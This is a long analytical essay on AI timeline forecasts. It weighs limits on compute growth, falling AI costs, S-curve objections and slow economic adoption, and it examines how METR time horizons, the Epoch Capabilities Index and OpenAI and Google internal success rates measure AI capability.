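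Training data and researchers are harder to count. Companies have already trained models on much of the best text on the internet. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because models produce their own practice material, but only for work that can be checked. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000, and there may not be enough good researchers to hire unless AI does much of the work. Each discovery also tends to make the next one harder, so a company whose research staff stopped growing would probably find improvements more slowly.

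These limits don't all take effect at once, but most point to slower growth in compute between about 2028 and the early 2030s. OpenAI's 2025 plans fall at the early end of that range.

### Falling costs

Many people reply that AI is getting cheaper very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004.

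Other measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI tracked prices directly only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier figures. Developers may also be selling below cost, so investors' subsidies could explain some of the fall. Benchmark costs also exclude retries and human checking, whose costs probably fall more slowly.

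Falling costs do more to ease Ord's worry about the expense of longer reasoning than the worry about compute growth. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it may cost $5,000 a year later, so people can soon afford whatever the best models can do. But Roodman and Bye measured the price of matching a score that some model had already reached. Reaching a new score still takes more compute or a better method. The price of matching a score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

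Cheaper AI helps pay for further growth because more customers buy it. Some of the improvements in algorithms and chips that make AI cheaper also make training more efficient. If these improvements continue after spending levels off, they could keep the yearly gain closer to 63% of its old level than to 29%.

### Why the forecast has two peaks

A slowdown in compute growth around 2030 changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median. Suppose a forecaster thinks strong AI needs about 10,000 times as much compute as today's largest systems use, and gives a two-in-three chance that the true figure is within a factor of about 30 of that. Suppose also that compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.5-fold a year after that.

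The chance that strong AI arrives in any one year then climbs to 7% in 2030, as compute grows quickly past many of the possible requirements. It drops to 3% in 2031, then rises again as compute slowly approaches the most likely requirement, reaching a second, lower peak of just under 5% around 2040. The median arrival date is the start of 2040. With fourfold growth throughout, it would be 2033.

The forecast depends heavily on when the slowdown begins. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring the median forward to early 2035. It also depends on how much compute strong AI requires. For someone who thinks that 100 times today's compute would be enough, the forecast has a single peak around 2030, and later growth matters little. Someone who thinks the requirement is a billion times today's compute will see only the later peak. People get two peaks if they are unsure whether the current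 boom will supply just enough compute for strong AI or fall just short. They should expect strong AI either fairly soon or much later, and if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, they should move their remaining forecast well into the future.

### The S-curve objection

A more general version of the argument is that every exponential levels off. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, compares AI to bacteria that multiply until they reach the edge of the dish. Their growth follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. The essay predicts that AI will level off at the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, because a model that has absorbed what people know can only learn more from experiments, which take time however clever the model is.

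That last point is reasonable for medicine but much weaker for mathematics, where the 2026 results needed no laboratory. Commenters on the essay also pointed out that people learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient ways of learning must exist. One accepted that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to flatten far above human level.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts that exponentials end but asks why critics so often think the end has come. He gives three examples. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and forecast that their growth would slow, but the next model released beat the forecast.

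The mistake is easy to make because an S-curve looks almost exponential early on. If pure exponential growth would have reached a value E, and the ceiling is K, the S-curve's value is E ÷ (1 + E/K). When E is a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below the exponential, a gap too small to notice in noisy benchmark data. When E equals the ceiling, the S-curve has reached half its final height and is clearly bending. Getting from the first point to the second takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months if the quantity doubles every six months. Until then, a forecaster can hardly tell this S-curve from one that has a ceiling ten times higher and bends 20 months later.

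So the early data can show how fast AI is improving, but not whether progress will slow before or after strong AI arrives. A sceptic needs separate evidence for that, such as figures on the supply of money or power.

Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. For someone who doesn't understand the drivers, he again suggests Lindy's law. He dates the current trend from 2019, so it was about seven years old. The rule gives a 22% chance that it breaks within two years and about a 40% chance that it breaks before 2031. The trend could also break upwards, since the rule concerns only how long a trend keeps its shape. But forecasters know a good deal about chip prices and how long data centres take to build, so they don't have to treat AI as a complete mystery.

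One of his own examples supports the case for a slowdown. The airspeed record rose as several new kinds of engine replaced ones that had reached their limits, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Engineers might have gone further, but nobody was willing to pay for the next technology. AI progress could stop for the same reason if a new generation of models cost trillions of dollars and earned too little to justify it.

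### Deliberate delay

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and its methods for keeping AI under control. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

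In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the postponement and estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. The delay is probably this short because Anthropic's researchers keep working and its competitors keep training.

Local opposition may cause longer delays. New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline for one of Oracle's data-centre projects, The Week reports, and Google halted work on two sites in Finland after a public outcry led to an environmental review. Companies can often build elsewhere, so these decisions delay individual projects more than the industry as a whole. A delay of several years would probably require the leading companies to stop together, or the governments that control permits and chip exports to force them to stop.

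## The argument that automating the economy will take decades

Some sceptics judge AI progress more by how much of the world's work AI has taken over than by what it can do. By that measure strong AI looks distant, because most jobs have changed little since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Two detailed versions of this view came out in April 2025. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that AI would need decades to become good and plentiful enough to do all office work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that firms and institutions would need decades to put even very capable AI to use.

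### Erdil's forecast for remote work

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) forecast when AI will fully automate remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home. His median was around 2045, and he gave roughly a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

People who expect automation sooner usually reason that AI has improved quickly and has little further to go. Erdil objected that no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work, so nobody knows how much progress remains. He instead compared the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA with the wages for jobs that people can do from home. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be near $30 trillion. He lowered it to $20 trillion because other countries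 have fewer such jobs. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

He did not expect it to keep growing so fast. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. For AI, he preferred to assume that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He added that allowing for any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades.

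That last claim is too strong. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |

Only a severe slowdown gives a wait of several decades. The $20 trillion target matters as much as the slowdown, because it is what employers pay people, and AI might do the same work for less. On the 30% path, the last three doublings of revenue take almost 19 of the 26 years, so if AI did the work for an eighth of the wages, the wait would shrink to about seven years.

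Erdil doubted that AI would be so cheap. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but he estimated that the AI agents of early 2025 had less than a tenfold advantage on research tasks. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moved on to work that evolution has made people good at, which is Moravec's paradox applied to cost. He thought AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced.

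He estimated that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, so all the world's brains together perform about 10^25. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21, the equivalent of four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains by 2045. He took 2045 as a natural date for AI's work to become more important to the economy than people's.

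The date depends heavily on how fast the stock of chips grows. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the pace of chip sales since 2024, it would match the computing power of all human brains by about 2033. At 1.5-fold a year, roughly what a constant budget would buy, it would do so in 2044. Remote workers are a small minority of the world's people, so AI could match their brains well before everyone's. The falling prices that Roodman and Bye measured weaken the case that AI labour will stay expensive, though they weaken it less for the newest abilities.

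### Whether AI research can outrun the economy

Many short timelines rely on AI speeding up its own research before it has automated most other work. Erdil called the extreme case a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up its own research through better algorithms alone, while the supply of chips hardly grows.

He doubted that AI research would be much easier to automate than remote work in general, because a researcher's job includes many messy tasks besides writing code and interpreting results. Researchers also need chips and data for their experiments, so millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. And many improvements in algorithms work only at large scale, so progress in software could stall if the amount of hardware stopped growing.

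Erdil conceded that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of compute no more than doubled. He put the chance of a software-only singularity at about 50% if his arguments failed, which suggests he was about 80% confident in them. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research doesn't settle whether software progress alone could cause such a speed-up, because Anthropic's compute has also been growing quickly.

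Erdil expected a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. Once AI had automated much of the world's work, the economy would grow faster and produce more chips and data, which would improve AI further. This acceleration begins only after broad automation, so it can't make broad automation happen sooner. He accordingly expected very fast economic growth later, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for US growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

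### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with earlier inventions that changed the economy slowly. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and then reorganise their work around them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation. In his example, diffusion begins when individuals create simple apps with the editor, and could end with software personalised to each user.

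An AI company can speed up invention on its own, but a useful product also has to be reliable. Customers then have to learn what it is good for, change their procedures and decide who is responsible when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay in these later stages. In an interview with Nidhi Singh, *Beyond Superintelligence* (2025), Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected its effects to unfold over decades. He and Narayanan don't expect the effects to be small, but Narayanan thinks that even transformative effects will come slowly, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which announced a talk by him.

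Low use of AI at work supports this argument. Narayanan's slides put generative AI's share of working hours at between 0.5% and 3.5%, although many people had tried it. Prospect also cites radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. But the models available when he made it did narrow jobs, such as finding one kind of abnormality in a scan, so the example is as much evidence of AI's limits at the time as of slow adoption by hospitals.

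In a follow-up essay of May 2025, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no level of AI ability would lead to sudden effects. In September they answered their critics in a guide to the original essay, published in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. According to the summary in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they replied to those who point to AI's rapid spread that millions of people can get access to a tool overnight, but building it into their work takes much longer. They also saw little middle ground with *AI 2027*. They argued that the two sides make different assumptions about how technology changes society, so averaging their dates would produce a forecast that neither side's reasoning supports.

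*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies, because a slow start is compatible with a very unusual later stage. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, on a personal site, the same critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Another critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan imagined company heads handing most of their big decisions to AI. This critic doubts that "normal" is the right word, because an AI that could do that well would be close to strong AI.

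### What the economic data show

Data centre construction is AI's most visible effect on the economy. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that it had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the boom with a world in which investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumed that 75% of the extra went on imports, mostly computers, and imports don't add to GDP. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing. Including the stock market boom that came with AI raised his estimate to about 0.6%.

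Economists' estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 range from 92% to about zero, largely because they treat imported equipment differently, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026).

Furman's 0.3% figure is weak evidence about automation because it measures money spent on building AI. His simulation would produce the same result if the finished data centres stood idle, since he deliberately left out any gains in productivity. He judged the signs of such gains so far "debatable and not large".

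Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view from other evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that firms were adopting AI quickly, but most used it lightly or not at all. AI's effects on jobs and productivity appeared small. US productivity growth had picked up, but mostly before generative AI could have caused it. The economists still think large and lasting effects are likely, with most of the transition ahead.

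Software should show the effects of AI earliest, since programmers were among the first to adopt it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. For autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone, the table shows developers' output after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

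| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

AI therefore raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review the code and prepare releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. If the two count equally, a simplified version of their model for one stage of production is:

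output = (½ · code^−3 + ½ · human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 24% with 2.8 times as much code and by only 26% with unlimited code.

The study also covered four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might appear. People who build small programs for themselves also have little reason to publish a release.

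*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Like the earlier data, these figures could not establish how much more usable software resulted.

The evidence on jobs could point to faster change. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are hiring too few people, not laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3%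 to 8% below its recent average, but it hardly changed across the wider economy.

Comparing employment with an old trend can't show what caused a shortfall, and the researchers name two possible causes besides AI. Interest rates rose, and firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic may have cut back afterwards. AI is also unlikely to have caused the whole decline, which began less than six months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had built it into their work. The drop in entry-level advertisements is better evidence of an effect from AI, because it is concentrated where firms use it. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, that would be under 5% of the jobs the trend predicted.

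### Being able to do the work and doing it

Strong AI could exist before people use it widely, or before anyone can afford to run enough copies to replace every office worker. Some forecasts in this debate are about when it will exist, and others are about when people will use it widely.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI exists that could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
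| Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Erdil, on Epoch AI's podcast | US economic growth exceeds 5% a year | Median 2055–2060 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Firms and institutions reorganise around AI | Over decades |

Erdil's calculations of revenue and compute both estimate when AI could replace workers on a large scale. By his figures, the chips of 2024 together had the computing power of four million brains. That is far too little to replace the world's office workers, but enough to run a strong AI if anyone had known how to build one. His estimate of 2045 is therefore compatible with strong AI arriving years earlier. Only his doubt that AI research can run ahead of the rest of the economy concerns how soon AI could become that capable.

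Slow diffusion can still delay strong AI indirectly. Customers' payments help fund the next generation of models, so slow adoption slows the growth of compute. It also gives developers fewer chances to learn from how their products fail in real use. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor think reaching AGI itself will take more innovation and diffusion. If they are right, a laboratory can't build strong AI first and look for customers afterwards.

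Slow adoption of today's AI is a poor guide to how fast strong AI would spread. Many current barriers exist because the systems are unreliable, need supervision and have to be connected to a firm's records. A strong AI could check its own work, write the connecting software and learn the firm's procedures. Demirer and colleagues' estimate is for software teams in which people still review the code, and that bottleneck would disappear if AI did the reviewing well. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity, but most firms already know how to take on a remote employee, and a strong AI could work like one.

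Legal and organizational barriers would also remain. Laws may require a licensed doctor or lawyer to sign off on a decision, courts have to decide who pays for mistakes, and managers may resist changes that threaten their own departments. Even if an AI drafted a new law, legislators would still have to pass it. New firms built around AI could pressure older ones to change, though less in medicine or government than in software.

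Small effects on GDP in 2026 don't show that strong AI is decades away, because AI that still needs supervision would have small effects however close strong AI is. But they make it harder to expect both strong AI in 2027 or 2028 and the gradual acceleration of economic growth that Paul Christiano described. If strong AI comes that soon, it will probably arrive while the economy still looks ordinary, much as Eliezer Yudkowsky expects.

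## Whether the charts of AI capability measure real work

AI has had little measurable effect on the economy so far, so people who expect strong AI within a few years rely mainly on charts of AI test results. To turn the best known of these, METR's chart of time horizons, into a date for strong AI, a forecaster has to assume that a model able to finish an eight-hour test problem could also do roughly eight hours of a person's job. Outsiders had little evidence on that point until the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at real work inside the companies.

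### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours therefore counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task.

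AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. In a March note on its statistical model, METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar problems. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

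odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

A task exactly as long as the horizon has 1 to 1 odds of success, or 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds reach 4 to 1.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the rest of the curve.

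| Length of task | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because this decline is gradual, a small change in the success rate a forecaster requires makes a large difference to the horizon.

The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

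### How fast the horizon has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper tested 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks and found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months.

METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days. For models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. But the new figure is just inside the old estimate's range of uncertainty, 129 to 211 days, and the change came as much from the revised set of tasks as from faster progress.

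Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for successive models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon at 50% success grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average. Horizons at 80% success are shorter and have grown less evenly. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', although its 50% horizon was then the longest on record. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours at 80%, a figure Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* takes from METR's chart.

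### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR's estimate for it ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, that range spans about 16 months of progress. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

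Adding longer tasks is expensive. To time one person on a 100-hour task, METR has to pay for two and a half weeks of full-time work, and it needs several people to get a fair average. Higher success rates are also hard to measure. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests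 for AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sayash Kapoor called the more creative tests a welcome change and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. But these tests take longer to grade, because a person has to read each proposed test and decide whether it is any good, whereas a program can mark a coding problem thousands of times. As METR moves towards the work that matters most for strong AI, its measurements will probably become slower and less exact.

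### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a substitute

Forecasters who want a horizon for a model that METR hasn't measured often estimate it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI builds the index with a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and each model gets the capability score that best explains its results:

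expected result = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

METR's curve has the same form, but uses the logarithm of the horizon for capability and the logarithm of task length for difficulty. If the index rises steadily, the horizon should therefore double at regular intervals. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

The horizon would double every four months at the AI Futures Project's figure of 15 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since the end of 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates give doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. METR found that progress on Anthropic's version had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but cautioned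 that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Using Anthropic's index, Benjamin Todd estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, well beyond the range in which METR can check the rule of thumb. The index also inherits any weakness that its benchmarks share. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index.

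### How test problems differ from jobs

METR's researchers acknowledge that their tasks differ from ordinary work. They use only tasks that a program can mark, which excludes most problems that require a sensible value judgement. None of the tasks involve working with or competing against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or heavily penalise mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these differences, and the small, unrepresentative group of people METR timed, make the chart almost useless for predicting whether AI will soon replace office workers.

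Some errors affect the level of the chart without affecting its slope. If METR's professionals all took three times as long as they should have, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The slope would be wrong only if that factor changed with the length of the task. People might, for instance, lose a larger share of their time to unfamiliar code on a long task than on a short one.

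*How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks strongly influenced where the leading models of 2025 appeared on the chart. The topics were public, so a company could train on similar problems without intending to cheat. With so few tasks, the luck of which ones METR included could easily move a model's score by more than ten percentage points. The larger set METR introduced in January reduces this problem, but only until models solve those tasks too.

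In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls 50% success a low bar and points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been alike, but those horizons would start from a very low level. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, though that figure is too sensitive to the fitted slope to take literally.

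METR has also tried comparing what people and AI agents spend to get the same improvement, instead of scoring tasks as pass or fail. In July 2026 it did this on a public project whose volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had spent roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from a version that the volunteers had already improved 78 times. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. METR is very unsure of the human cost, and newer models might do better, but an automated researcher would have to do this kind of work well.

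Time horizons can also understate what AI can do. By early 2026, agents had written working, if imperfect, versions of a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Such projects would take people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. But they have exact specifications, so an agent can keep testing its work until it passes.

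### Naam's critique

In November 2026 Ramez Naam compared the charts with the companies' own figures. He found that AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

The usual conversion from the ECI gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which works out at about six hours and nine hours. *AI 2027* overestimated real tasks even more, by a factor of more than 100. It forecast that agents would be doing tasks of several months by now and of more than a year by the end of 2027, though those forecasts have since been revised. Naam thinks the cause is selection bias, because people who build benchmarks choose tasks that a machine can mark.

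On an exponential trend, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings. With a doubling time of four months, AI would handle real work of the length shown on today's charts in about 20 months. Google's 41-fold gap would take a little over 21 months to close. If performance on real work improves as fast as benchmark results, Naam's argument adds less than two years to a short timeline.

Naam argues that the real horizon also improves much more slowly, which matters far more than the current gap. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months and the real one every eight, the gap would grow from 33-fold to about 93-fold in a year. Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Google published figures for only one period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model, so all the evidence on growth comes from OpenAI.

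### What OpenAI counts as a task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains how the company produced its first figures in September. Those figures measure something quite different from METR's horizon.

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A self-contained test problem with clear instructions | A request that a researcher made to a coding agent |
| Length | Time that skilled people new to the problem needed | An estimate of the time a human would need |
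| Judge of success | A program with fixed criteria | An AI system that looks for evidence of the outcome, leaving out uncertain cases |
| Help from people | None | At least one intervention in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks |

The timings probably explain a large part of the gap. METR compares its tasks to work that a new employee or freelance contractor could do, because the people it times have never seen the problem before. An insider who works with the same code every day would finish much sooner, perhaps up to ten times faster according to estimates Naam cites. If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider that fast, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings, or about seven months. If insiders are only three times as fast, an 11-fold gap remains, or about 14 months.

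OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes, which could bias its results either way. If most of them were failures, the published success rates are too high. Help from people also makes OpenAI's agents look better than METR's, which work alone. In November OpenAI reported success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

Agents can also be useful on tasks far beyond their 80% horizon. OpenAI's AI "research intern" works under human direction on well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. A researcher who can recognise a bad result quickly may be happy to delegate a task that the agent fails half the time.

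### Whether real work is improving more slowly

Seven months of results appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete in about a quarter of attempts therefore more than doubled in seven months, which doesn't look like a dramatic slowdown.

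Reliability is a stronger reason to doubt the charts. METR's formula gives a rough horizon for each month if tasks of 2–4 hours are counted as 2.8 hours and tasks of 4–8 hours as 5.7, the logarithmic midpoints. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of about 19 months. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so their success rate now falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

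This calculation only weakly supports Naam's claim about the 80% horizon, because it uses two points for each month and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those at either point. Because of rounding in the published percentages alone, the change in the 80% horizon could be anything from a fall to more than a doubling.

Impossible requests affect the 80% horizon most. If one request in five was impossible, a perfect agent would complete at most 80%, even on the easiest work. Allowing for this in the October figures raises the estimated 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 minutes if one request in ten was impossible, and to 44 minutes if one in five was. Naam made a similar correction and says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions. Even at 44 minutes, the horizon of OpenAI's agents would be about a twelfth of the nine hours that the charts imply.

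OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If researchers made equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If 70% of the requests were for monitoring, it would be 63%, even if the agents were no better. Changes in tasks could also hide improvement. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, and they may also be choosing harder problems among tasks of similar length.

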